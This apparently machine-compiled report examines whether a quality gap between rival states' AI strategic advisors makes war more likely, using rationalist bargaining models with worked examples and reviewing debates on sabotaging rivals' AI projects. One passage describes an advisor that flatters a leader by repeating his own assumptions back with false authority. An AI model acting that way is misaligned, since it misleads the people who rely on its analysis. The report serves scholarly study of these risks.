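# Unequal AI advisors between rivals and the risk of war

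## AI advisors, war and bargaining: the background

An AI strategic advisor is an AI system that helps leaders forecast, plan or judge their chances in a dispute with a rival, while people make the decision. Several governments have begun to use such systems, and there is no reason to expect two rivals to have equally good ones. An advisor gap is a difference in quality between two rivals' AI strategic advisors. It is not known whether such a gap makes war more likely. Research on this question draws on recent reporting about military and intelligence AI, and on a much older theory of why states fight when they could bargain.

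### What the systems do

An AI advisor has roughly four jobs. It can forecast events, such as by estimating the probability that a neighbour will mobilise before the spring. It can propose courses of action and compare them. In a war game, it can play one side or both, or work out what each move would lead to. It can also estimate what an adversary's leaders intend, which is hard to check because those leaders have good reason to hide it.

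Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, complain that scholars and officials have focused on AI used in the conduct of war, which includes autonomous weapons and systems that recommend targets, like those that Israel used in Gaza. A targeting system helps a force that is already fighting choose what to hit, whereas an AI advisor informs the earlier decision about whether to fight at all, and on what terms to settle instead. Erskine and Miller also discuss automated self-defence, in which a machine's response to a cyberattack, for example, could start a war. This is not advice, because no person makes the decision.

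The best-documented examples are American. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for commercial technology, gave Scale AI a prototype contract for a planning system called Thunderforge. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Indo-Pacific Command and European Command would receive it first and that it would include software from Anduril and Microsoft. Defense One (2025) lists campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation and "strategic assessment" among its stated purposes. Several AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) criticise a war plan in parallel and flag weaknesses that human planners have missed. Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise that June, while the project was still at an early stage, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*.

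A year later the Air Force used its own system, WarMatrix, for the first time. The U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability* (2026) describes a two-week game in March with more than 150 participants. The game's findings, which went to the Secretary of the Air Force and the Chief of Staff, concerned future concepts and what forces to build, rather than whether to fight. On 30 November 2026 Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force department's studies and analysis, said that the service would apply the same AI tools to both the American side and the simulated enemy. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood also hopes to build artificial "personas" of commanders. He agreed that a simulation of Chinese decision-making could be especially useful, since China has fought no recent major regional war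 for Americans to study.

Intelligence agencies are also adopting AI. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, as saying that the CIA had more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had generated its first intelligence report with AI. The planned "coworkers" will draft key judgments and compare drafts with the agency's standards of analysis, but Ellis said they would not do the analysts' thinking. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024. Collins (2026), in *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI*, reports that the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, plans an AI mission center as part of a reorganisation due to be fully working in January 2027.

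Most of this comes from officials describing their own programs, and none of it shows an AI system helping a head of government choose between war and peace. Erskine and Miller think such use is imminent. For now, they point to indirect influence through intelligence analysis, and to reported trials of systems that try to anticipate an enemy's attacks. The quality of Chinese or Russian equivalents is harder to judge. The Air Force is still working with the intelligence agencies to understand how adversaries might use AI in war.

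### What makes one advisor better than another

One AI advisor can be better than another in some ways and worse in others. In *AI and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal, a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name William Martin describes intelligence as a service to which decision-makers delegate their senses and their sense-making, in order to reduce uncertainty and gain an advantage. Access to secret data belongs to the senses. A brilliant model that has only newspapers may know less about a rival's missiles than a mediocre one with satellite photographs and intercepted calls.

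In sense-making, accuracy is how often the advisor is right, and calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Two advisors that each pick the correct outcome eight times in ten are equally accurate. If one gives its picks a probability of 80 per cent and the other gives 100 per cent, only the first is well calibrated, and a leader who relies on the second will take risks that its record does not justify. Planning is a separate skill, because an advisor may correctly predict that an offensive will fail and still be unable to find one that would succeed.

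Resistance to tampering also matters. Even an excellent system loses its value, or becomes a danger, if a rival can corrupt its data or break into the machines that run it. Bureau of AI's *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (2026) reports an attack on an unclassified system that American analysts use to examine open sources, though it is unknown what the attackers took, if anything.

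Finally, even a superb AI advisor gives a state no lead if its leaders don't consult it, but leaders can also trust it too much. Erskine and Miller worry about automation bias, the human tendency to trust and follow what a computer produces. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns of something closer to flattery, in which the AI repeats a leader's own assumptions back to him with "the authority of objective analysis".

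One rival may have the stronger AI model while the other has better spies or a more attentive president. Any claim that one state is better advised therefore needs to specify in what respect.

### Why a deal should be possible

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that could foresee how a war would end would do better to agree on that outcome without fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) turned the old puzzle of why governments still fight into a simple model that much later work has used.

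Suppose that A and B dispute something they can divide, such as territory, worth 1 in total. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, and the war costs each side 0.1. Fighting is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to A and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to B. A prefers any share above 0.5 to war. B prefers any share above 0.3, which leaves A with less than 0.7. The bargaining range is the set of splits that both sides prefer to war, which here are those that give A between 0.5 and 0.7. If p is A's chance of winning and cA and cB are the two sides' costs, the range runs from p − cA to p + cB, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

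Fearon's result assumes that there is a true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. The third assumption looks like the weakest, since two princes cannot share a throne. Fearon replies that governments can usually add money or concessions on other issues until they reach a division both sides prefer to war. Powell (2006) went further and argued that apparent indivisibility is really a form of the commitment problem, explained below.

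In this model, bad advice could rule out a deal. If B's leaders know the true odds but A's advisor puts A's chance of winning at 0.85 instead of 0.6, A's leaders will refuse anything below 0.75 while B's will concede no more than 0.7, so no deal is possible. If the advisor had said 0.7, they could still have agreed on anything from 0.6 to 0.7. In general, when only one side is wrong, its overconfidence eliminates the bargaining range once the error reaches the combined costs of war, here 0.2. The lower those costs seem, the smaller the error needed. If the advisor instead underestimates A's chance, a deal remains possible, but A's leaders would be willing to settle for less than they could have got.

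### Two reasons why deals fail

One standard explanation for war is private information, which is something one side knows about its strength, costs or resolve that the other does not. Private information alone is not enough to cause war, because the two sides could tell each other what they know and avoid fighting. But Fearon argues that each side also wants a good deal, which gives it a reason to hide or misrepresent what it knows. A weak state gains by pretending to be strong, so its rival discounts every claim of strength, including the true ones. A strong state may prefer to keep quiet, because explaining how it plans to win would help its enemy prepare.

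Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff estimated an even chance, provided that the attack began at once. These estimates add up to well over 100 percent, so they cannot both be right. Japan had a far superior intelligence service, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their largely untested army. They could not simply announce this, because the Russians had no reason to believe them and the details would have spoiled a first strike. The Russians, confident of their strength, made no real compromise over Korea or Manchuria. Japan, the better-informed side, was less confident than Russia, and it was the side that attacked.

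Fearon holds that two fully rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same odds. If analysts read the same evidence and disagree because one of them handles its complexity better, he calls that bounded rationality rather than private information. By this standard, a gap in the secret data available to rivals' AI advisors creates private information, while a gap in the quality of their models is, at least at first, a matter of bounded rationality. The distinction is not very sharp, because a conclusion that only one side's system can reach, and that its leaders keep to themselves, works much like any other secret. Fearon suspected that bounded rationality might be the bigger source of disagreement about relative power. Rational leaders should lower their estimate of their own odds of victory when a rival stands unexpectedly firm, and he knew of no clear instance in which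 any had done so.

The other standard reason is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it once it is stronger. This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about anything. Suppose that a prize worth 1 is divided every year, and that both sides value each year's prize at nine-tenths of the one before, so that the whole future is worth 10. Each side loses 1 by fighting, again a tenth of the total, and the winner takes this year's prize and all later ones. B has a 0.6 chance of winning today, but only 0.5 from next year. If B fights now, it can expect 6 − 1 = 5. If it waits, A can offer it all of this year's prize, worth 1. But from next year A will be strong enough to insist on 0.6 of each prize, which leaves B with 0.4 of a future worth 9, or 3.6. Peace is therefore worth 4.6 to B, so B attacks. A would gladly promise to stay moderate,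 but no court exists to enforce the promise. If B's chance were going to fall only to 0.55, peace would be worth 5.05 and B would wait.

That is a preventive war, a war begun now for fear of being weaker later. B may start one just because it dislikes the peace it will have to accept, even if it doesn't expect A to invade. German leaders in 1914 had a similar fear about the growth of Russian power, though Fearon doubts that this fear alone would have caused the war. Two perfect advisors would not have kept A and B at peace, because A and B already agree completely about the odds.

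A state fights a pre-emptive war when it expects an attack within hours or days and sees an advantage in striking first. Suppose that A wins with probability 0.75 if it strikes first and 0.5 if B does, and that each side again loses 0.1 of the prize by fighting. A will refrain from attacking only if it has at least 0.65 of the prize, and B only if A has no more than 0.6, so no division satisfies both. Fearon thinks that such a large advantage is rare, and that a smaller one does harm by narrowing the range of divisions both sides would accept, which makes other obstacles to a deal harder to overcome.

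These conditions do not predict when a particular war will start. In *War Is in the Error Term*, Gartzke (1999) argued that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compared explaining the outbreak of an individual war to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. The reasonable question about an advisor gap is therefore whether it changes the odds of war.

An AI advisor could affect the risk of war by changing what leaders believe about p, a side's probability of winning, or by changing p itself. A side with better plans may win more often with the same weapons, so equal weapons do not guarantee equal chances of winning. If two rivals have the same weapons, stakes and costs of fighting, but one has a better AI strategic advisor, is war between them more likely, less likely or about as likely as it would be if their advisors were equally good?

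## The case that a gap causes war through private information

One view is that unequal AI advisors make war more likely because the better one gives its owners information about how a war would go that their rivals lack. For example, two states might have similar forces, with neither able to say who would win. One of them simulates the war thousands of times on a system that its rival lacks, and learns that its air defences would hold out for weeks rather than days. Its leaders now expect more from any settlement, so they demand more. The rival's leaders see no change in its ships and missiles, so they assume the higher demand is a bluff.

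A state may not know what its rival's AI advisor has found, or even whether the rival has one. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that satellite images reveal much about an adversary's weapons and help analysts estimate the capacity of its data centers, but that it is far harder to tell from afar which algorithms run inside them. This should get harder still once developers keep their most advanced models internal for longer, although a few spies inside the rival's leading project would help a good deal. The advisor's findings are even harder to discover than its existence, because a spy who confirmed that the system existed might still not learn what it had concluded about a particular island.

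### A model of learning in secret

Models of crisis bargaining usually assume that one side already knows its own strength. In *Learning When to Fight*, Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa (2026) instead let a state decide whether to find out. Two states dispute a prize worth 1, and neither knows how strong one of them, the receiver, would be in a war. The receiver may spend resources to learn this. The other state, the proposer, then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer without knowing whether the receiver investigated or what it found. The receiver either accepts or goes to war.

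The hidden strength can affect the receiver's odds of winning, its own costs of fighting, or both. The odds are the natural case for an AI strategic advisor that judges who would win. They concern both states, because raising the receiver's chance of winning lowers the proposer's.

Gibilisco and colleagues have in mind learning through secret exercises, weapons tests and proxy conflicts. One purpose of Russia's Zapad exercises in 1999 was to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be. They do not write about AI, but this report applies their model to it by treating "learning" as consulting a better advisor. The model fits fairly well, because a government can consult an advisor in private, and doing so takes money, staff and the work of supplying the advisor with secret data.

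### A worked example

Suppose the receiver's chance of winning lies somewhere between 0.35 and 0.65, with every value equally likely, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.1. Without an advisor, the receiver can rely only on the average, 0.5, so it expects a payoff of 0.4 from fighting. The proposer knows this and offers 0.4, which the receiver accepts. The two states avoid war, and the proposer keeps everything they save by doing so.

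But that offer makes advice valuable, because the receiver does equally well by accepting or fighting, so any news could change its decision. Half the time the advisor would report a chance above 0.5, and the receiver would then gain an average of 0.075 by fighting. Advice is therefore worth half that, or 0.0375. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that this holds generally in their model, where the best offer to an uninformed rival is also the one that gives it the most reason to become informed.

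Now suppose the proposer is sure that the receiver has consulted its advisor. Fighting is worth between 0.25 and 0.55 to the receiver, and only the receiver knows the exact value. If the proposer raises its offer by 0.01, it has a one in thirty chance of winning over a receiver that would otherwise have fought. Avoiding that war is worth 0.2 to the proposer, so the expected gain is about 0.0067. But the proposer also gives up the extra 0.01 to any receiver that would have accepted the lower offer. At an offer of 0.40, the probability of that is one half, so the expected loss is 0.005 and the increase is worth making. At 0.45, the probability is two thirds and the expected loss equals the expected gain, so the proposer stops there. A receiver whose chance of winning is above 0.55 rejects this offer, so war follows in a third of cases, even though the advisor is right and neither government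 has made a mistake.

Advice is worth less to a receiver that expects the better offer of 0.45. It gives the receiver a one-in-three chance of gaining 0.05 on average, so it is worth about 0.0167. If consulting the advisor costs less than that, the receiver always does it, and if it costs more than 0.0375, the receiver never does. Between these two figures, the proposer cannot be sure whether the receiver is informed. It would offer 0.45 if it assumed so, which would make advice not worth buying, but 0.40 if it assumed otherwise, which would make advice worth buying. The receiver therefore consults its advisor unpredictably, and the proposer makes an intermediate offer that leaves the receiver indifferent between buying advice and going without it.

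| Cost of consulting the advisor | How often the receiver consults it | Offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0167 | Always | 0.45 | 33% |
| 0.028 | 91% of the time | 0.42 | 39% |
| Just under 0.0375 | 86% of the time | Just over 0.40 | 43% |
| Above 0.0375 | Never | 0.40 | 0 |

The middle rows follow from the paper's formulas. For an offer x, the probability that the receiver consults its advisor is 0.3/(0.75 − x), and the probability of war is (0.55 − x)/(0.75 − x). War is most likely just before advice becomes too expensive to buy, although the receiver consults its advisor less often there. A receiver will pay for expensive advice only if it expects a low offer, and it is more likely to refuse a low offer. If a good advisor became steadily cheaper, the risk of war in this example would jump from zero to 43 per cent when the advisor first became worth paying for, then fall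 to about 33 per cent.

### Why the gap does the harm

The same knowledge is harmless if both sides have it. If both learn that the receiver's chance of winning is 0.62, fighting is worth 0.52 to the receiver, so the proposer offers 0.52 and the receiver accepts. The same holds for any other chance of winning. In the worked example, then, war comes only when one side knows the receiver's strength and the other does not.

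The receiver would still prefer to be the only side that knows its strength. If both sides learn it, the receiver's share averages 0.40, which is no better than with no advisor. If the receiver alone learns it, the receiver gets 0.467 on average, before paying for the advice, while the proposer's average falls from 0.60 to 0.467. The wars destroy 0.067 on average, and the proposer loses more than that. So a government can be right to want a private advisor even though it leaves the two states worse off in total.

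The risk of war is higher still when the rival does not suspect that the advisor exists. Gibilisco and colleagues assume that the proposer knows the receiver could have learned its strength, and at what cost. A proposer that had never heard of the advisor would keep offering 0.40, and an informed receiver would refuse half the time, so the chance of war would be 50 per cent, higher than any figure in the table. Suspicion therefore reduces the risk somewhat, because it leads the proposer to offer more.

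When war is cheap, suspicion has the opposite effect. Suppose that fighting costs each side only 0.05. The proposer would offer 0.45 to an uninformed receiver but only 0.40 to an informed one, since the war that a higher offer might prevent is no longer so expensive. If the receiver always consults its advisor, war follows in two thirds of cases. If advice is moderately expensive, the proposer sometimes offers 0.40 to a receiver that has consulted nobody and would gladly have taken 0.45. Gibilisco and colleagues call this triggering war "accidentally". With these numbers the receiver skips its advisor only 4 per cent of the time, so such accidents are rare, but they show that merely suspecting a rival of having better advice can be enough to start a war. (Learning can also bring peace in these conditions, because a receiver may discover that it is weak enough to accept a poor offer.)

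### Why the better-advised side cannot just say what it knows

A receiver whose advisor puts its chance of winning at 0.65 cannot get 0.55 just by announcing this, because a weak receiver would make the same claim. Fearon showed that when announcements carry no penalty, the rival makes the same demand whatever it hears and the risk of war does not change, as long as the rival does not choose among demands at random. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning made little impression in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Jagow, had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Leaders can make themselves believed by taking steps that a bluffer would avoid, such as mobilising troops, but those steps often bring war closer.

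A state can sometimes prove its strength easily. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) describes a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, surrounded by a far larger Confederate army in September 1862. The garrison's commander, John Wilder, refused to surrender on the enemy's word and asked to see the army for himself. A Confederate general let him ride along the lines and count the guns, and Wilder surrendered without another battle. In most bargaining models, an option like this would end the danger of war, because strong states would use it and everyone would recognise those that didn't as weak.

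Lindsey argues that a state may decline to offer proof because an informed enemy fights better, which was one of Japan's reasons for keeping quiet in 1904. In 1944 the Allies had secretly developed mobile harbours for a landing in Normandy, which had no deep-water port, and they expected the Germans to prepare a stronger defence at Calais. Telling the Germans about the harbours might have made the Allied threat more convincing, but it would have spoiled the landing.

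This applies fairly strongly to AI strategic advisors because one of their jobs is to find plans. Suppose an advisor finds a plan that gives its side a 0.65 chance of winning against an unprepared enemy, but only 0.5 once the enemy knows about it. If war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, fighting with the plan still secret is worth 0.55. After disclosure, the bargaining range runs from 0.40 to 0.60, and an even split of the gains, which Lindsey assumes, gives the better-advised side 0.50. That side therefore does better by keeping the plan secret and fighting. Lindsey also finds that war can come when the uninformed side *over*estimates its enemy, since it may then spread its defences against attacks the enemy could never make. A state that overestimates its rival's advisor could make this mistake.

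Wilder could count the cannon himself, but a forecast is only as convincing as the system that produced it. *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, part of a summer research project at the Stanford Existential Risk Institute, suggests that states may disagree about which prediction services to trust and each run a national one, especially if nobody can see how the systems reach their answers. To prove that a forecast was sound, a government might have to hand over the secret data behind it, and perhaps the model too. It could more easily show that it owns an impressive advisor, but that would not tell the rival what the advisor had concluded.

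States may even choose to make their strength hard to judge. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori 2008), two states begin with no private information and invest in their armed forces before they bargain. Each has an incentive to keep the other uncertain of its exact strength, although this creates a risk of war. Meirowitz and Sartori use the result to explain why governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about the balance of power. The result also gives reason to doubt that better prediction will settle such disagreements, because a state that knows its rival is trying to predict it can arm less predictably or hide more. The Stanford project makes this argument about AI. Its author notes that states with reconnaissance satellites are significantly less likely to take part in high-casualty disputes, but doubts that AI prediction would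 have a similar effect, because military strength and the costs of war are hard to predict and easy to misrepresent.

### How much depends on the assumptions

The single take-it-or-leave-it offer is a simplification. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) studied every bargaining procedure in which either side can reject a settlement and fight. They found that some procedures always prevent war if states are uncertain only about each other's costs of war, but that no procedure always does so if states are uncertain about their relative strength and the costs of war are low enough.

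A version of their reasoning applies to the example. A procedure that always avoids war must give every receiver the same share, because otherwise a weak receiver would imitate a strong one, and that share must satisfy the strongest. When war takes 0.1 from each side's payoff, the share is 0.55, which leaves the proposer with 0.45. The proposer would average 0.40 by fighting, so a mediator who suggested this split could prevent war. War occurs in the model only because the proposer does slightly better, at 0.467, by gambling on a lower offer. When war takes only 0.05 from each side, the strongest receiver needs 0.60. That leaves the proposer with 0.40, less than the 0.45 it would average by fighting, so no mediator can guarantee peace without outside money. Extra rounds of talks do not necessarily help either. Chadefaux's *What the Enemy Knows* describes a two-period game with no peaceful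 equilibrium.

The order of moves matters more. Gibilisco and colleagues point out that if the receiver saw the offer before deciding whether to learn, the proposer could sometimes make it good enough to accept without learning. In the example, if consulting the advisor costs 0.01, an offer of 0.473 is enough, which leaves the proposer 0.527. With this order of moves, war disappears whenever advice costs more than about 0.0005. This looks like a serious weakness in the argument, though AI may be an exception because once a government has built the system and connected it to its secret data, asking one more question costs almost nothing. The proposer can then no longer gain by making an offer generous enough to keep its rival from asking.

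When advice is almost free, it is also easier to work out how large a gap must be to be dangerous. If the advisor reveals only the odds of winning, the chance of war is 1 minus the ratio of the combined costs of war to the width of the range of possible odds. In the example, that is 1 − 0.2/0.3, or one third. If the range is narrower than the combined costs, say from 0.45 to 0.55, the proposer offers enough to satisfy even the strongest receiver, and the risk of war nearly disappears. An advisor that only refines what everyone already roughly knew would therefore do little harm through private information.

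A more serious problem is that only one side in the model can learn. The example compares a private advisor with no advisor and with shared knowledge, but two real rivals with equally good advisors would each give their own system their own secrets and keep what they learned private. Fey and Ramsay's result about relative strength covers uncertainty on both sides, so equal advisors would not guarantee peace. The model supports the claim that one-sided knowledge can cause war between rational states, but it does not show that two good advisors are safer than one. Gibilisco and colleagues leave for future work the case in which the proposer can also learn, because its offer would then reveal part of what it knew.

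They also assume that whatever the receiver learns is true. A real advisor will sometimes be wrong, and if leaders on both sides believe favourable forecasts too readily, they can reach mutual optimism even if neither has private information.

An advisor's effect on the risk of war also depends on what it advises about. Sorokin and Winter (2026), in *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, study a confrontation in which each side decides how long to hold out while the risk of disaster grows, and in which better information lets a side learn only how much winning would be worth to it. This kind of information mostly helps. In one example, the prize for winning may be worth up to ten times what a side gets by backing down, and the chance of a peaceful end rises from 0.286 when neither side knows its own stakes to 0.533 when both do. A small improvement for one side alone also helps if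 the two start out equal, about half as much as the same improvement for both. If they start out unequal, it can make disaster more likely. Sorokin and Winter make no claim about facts that matter to both sides, such as relative strength, so their result does not contradict the worked example. It suggests that a gap in judging the odds is more dangerous than a gap in judging one's own interests.

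An advisor can also close an information gap by telling a government what its rival already knows about the rival's own forces. This may be why *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* reaches a different conclusion about unequal pairs. It predicts that private information will become less likely to cause war between a great power and a small power if only the great power gains much better prediction, while the risk between two great powers will hardly change. That seems right if the great power's system mainly uncovers what the small power is hiding, but wrong if it mainly discovers things that neither side knew, such as how an untried combination of weapons would perform, because then only the great power has the new knowledge.

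There is no record of AI advisors to test this argument against, and older cases provide only indirect evidence. Gibilisco and colleagues cite research by Tchaouchev on the spread of gunpowder artillery in the fifteenth century, which found that uncertainty about what cannons could do fuelled conflict at first, and that battlefield demonstrations later reduced it by bringing states' beliefs into line. That fits the view that war becomes less likely once both sides know the same thing, though states could see cannons used in battle, while an advisor's forecasts may stay secret until the war is over. Gibilisco and colleagues also caution against inferring too much from correlations between uncertainty and war, because states choose when to learn about their own strength, and the conditions that make learning worthwhile, such as small expected losses from fighting, can make war more or less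 likely for other reasons.

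## The case that a gap invites attack while the balance is shifting

On another view, an advisor gap could lead two governments to fight even if they have no secrets from each other, including how good their AI advisors are, and agree about who would probably win. This is because the gap will change. If it is about to widen, the worse-advised side has a reason to attack before its chances get worse. The better-advised side has a reason to attack if the gap is about to close, while it still has its lead. Either war would be preventive, because the attacker expects its position to weaken.

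### Why a promise of later restraint is not enough

A rising state would rather make concessions to its declining rival than fight it. But according to Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, the rising state can concede only so much at once. It has to promise the rest for later years, when it may be able to get more by fighting than by keeping its promise.

As in the earlier example of preventive war, the prize is worth 1 a year, and each year counts nine-tenths as much as the one before. B, the declining side, would win a war today with probability 0.5, and each side loses 0.5 once if they fight. War now is therefore worth 5 − 0.5 = 4.5 to B. If B's chance of winning falls to 0.3 next year and stays there, a war next year would be worth only 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 to B, and A need not offer more than that. That 2.5 is worth 2.25 today, so even if A hands over the whole of this year's prize,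 peace is worth only 1 + 2.25 = 3.25 to B, and B attacks. If B's chance fell only to 0.45, the same concession would make peace worth 4.6, and B would not attack.

Next year, A could give B more than it has to, but B cannot expect A to accept less than A could get by fighting. This limits how much A can credibly promise B now.

| B's chance of winning next year | Value of peace to B if A later bargains as hard as it can | Value of peace to B if A later concedes all it credibly can | Result (war now is worth 4.5) |
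|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 4.60 | 5.50 | Peace |
| 0.40 | 4.15 | 5.05 | Depends on A |
| 0.30 | 3.25 | 4.15 | War |

With these numbers, B may attack if it expects to lose more than about 6 percentage points, and will certainly attack if it expects to lose more than about 16.

The speed of the shift matters too. If B's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.3 over four years, by 0.05 a year, A can keep the peace by giving B 0.9 of the first year's prize and a little less in each of the next three. After that, B has to settle for a quarter. B ends up as weak as in the example that led to war, but A can always offer enough to make waiting worthwhile. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell adds that loans or foreign aid could also help a rising state by letting it offer more immediately.

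How much war destroys also matters. The example assumes a small one-off loss, but Powell thinks it may be more natural to assume that war destroys a fraction of everything in dispute. If that fraction is a tenth, and both sides care about the future almost as much as the present, no deal can hold once the shift in the odds exceeds about 11 points. If war destroys a quarter, the threshold is 33 points. If it destroys half or more, a workable deal exists however far the odds move. This is a reason to doubt that a modest change in the odds would make two nuclear-armed states fight.

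### When the leader is the one in a hurry

The same arithmetic applies to a better-advised side whose lead is about to end. Suppose two rivals are evenly matched, except that for one year a better advisor raises one side's chance of winning to 0.6. Fighting during that year is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 to the leader. If it waits, it can get at most the whole of this year's prize and then a return to equality, which together are worth 5.05 if the rival then bargains hard. The leader therefore does better by attacking. The rival would gladly promise to keep making concessions after it catches up, but it would have no reason to keep its word. In this example, raising the leader's chance of winning by about 6 percentage points for one year is enough to make attacking the better choice. The threshold is about 15 points if the rival later concedes all it credibly can.

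Some people in the AI industry have argued that even a short lead in AI could be very valuable. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that "a lead of mere months could be decisive". It also cites Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, as saying that a company or country could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. Both are talking about AI that speeds up its own development. A leader who believed them and whose country was ahead might see no need to attack, but would have a strong reason to use the lead to keep rivals behind.

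A lead can also last longer than it appears. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a follower six months behind initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs twelve months to catch up, because there is less left to copy as the gap closes. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months. These numbers illustrate the model and are not estimates of any country's position.

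Gan uses the model to study a treaty to pause frontier AI. A follower that cheats would need twelve months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause but under six after two years, because computing power keeps growing. In the main example, the treaty becomes unsustainable after about 19 months, because the monitoring needed to deter cheating then costs more than the treaty is worth. An agreement to keep two rivals' advisors at the same level might weaken similarly, although advisors depend on secret data and trained staff as well as computing power.

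An advisor can also give a state an advantage that lasts only a few days, for example by finding a flaw in the enemy's air defences that the enemy will soon repair. Powell treats the advantage of striking first as another kind of shifting power, because a state that goes on bargaining loses power by giving up surprise and letting its rival strike first instead.

The two temptations do not usually arise together, because the better-advised side gains by waiting while the gap widens, and the worse-advised side gains by waiting once it starts to close. The better-advised side is probably better able to notice its own window for attack, because it knows what its advisor can do, while its rival has to predict a capability it has never had.

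### From superintelligence to advisors

Most writers who apply this reasoning to AI have superintelligence in mind, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every intellectual task. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no great power would stand by while a rival built it alone. They expected threatened states to sabotage the rival's project, by cyberattack or even strikes on its data centers and power supply. They hoped the prospect of sabotage would deter states from racing to build superintelligence. They called this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear deterrence.

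Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that a state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop and field new weapons faster than anyone else, and they think this speed matters more than any particular weapon. Rivals could not rely on the state's assurances that it would use this power peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja add that a country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer outright preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's work or stealing its models.

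Critics doubt that MAIM would be stable. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that MAIM lacks a red line as clear as the one in nuclear deterrence, which is a nuclear attack. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also concludes that the current proposal fails the usual conditions for stable deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can tolerate some vagueness. Nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring an American nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. They also propose a red line for MAIM, the point at which AI systems design their successors without human involvement. A similar line is hard to identify for an advisor, because it improves with each software update and each new source of data, and no single update would obviously justify a strike.

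Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, start from a similar premise but use it to argue against racing. They argue that if superintelligence could defeat another country's nuclear deterrent, that country might risk a limited attack on data centers and chip factories, hoping to contain the war that followed. They cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though this is better evidence of what the players found plausible than of what governments would do. In their view, the leader in a race could avoid serious risk of such a war only if its rivals did not grasp the stakes, if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals thought they could still win. Katzke and Futerman think none of these conditions offers a safe way out.

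All three conditions look easier to meet for an advisor. Planning software is less alarming than a bid for superintelligence, and easier to hide. Rivals can also expect to keep up. Katzke and Futerman themselves hold that other states could maintain rough parity if military gains from AI were gradual. Hiding an advisor removes the rival's reason for a preventive attack, but it also creates private information, which can cause war in another way.

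Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough probabilities on the MAIM argument, with China as the country behind. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China would sabotage American AI badly enough to delay it by six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Together, these estimates imply about a 25 per cent chance that China carries out the sabotage and the United States backs down, and a 17 per cent chance that China carries it out and the United States refuses. The second outcome is more dangerous, although the sabotage might consist only of cyberattacks. These are one analyst's judgments, and they do not apply to AI advisors because the first step fails. Delaney says the size of the gap matters,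 and a government is unlikely to expect to lose its independence because a rival's generals have a better planning tool.

Even for superintelligence, opinions differ widely on how likely a preventive attack is. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival would gain a decisive advantage. But they find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless, and leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. However, they also note that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of estimates of the likelihood of preventive conflict and RAND's researchers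 at the low end.

One of the worries Rendall and colleagues raise does apply to advisors. Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, two governments may disagree about which way the balance is moving. The worse-advised side has to use its inferior advisor to help judge how fast it is falling behind, and it could start a war over a shift that would not have happened.

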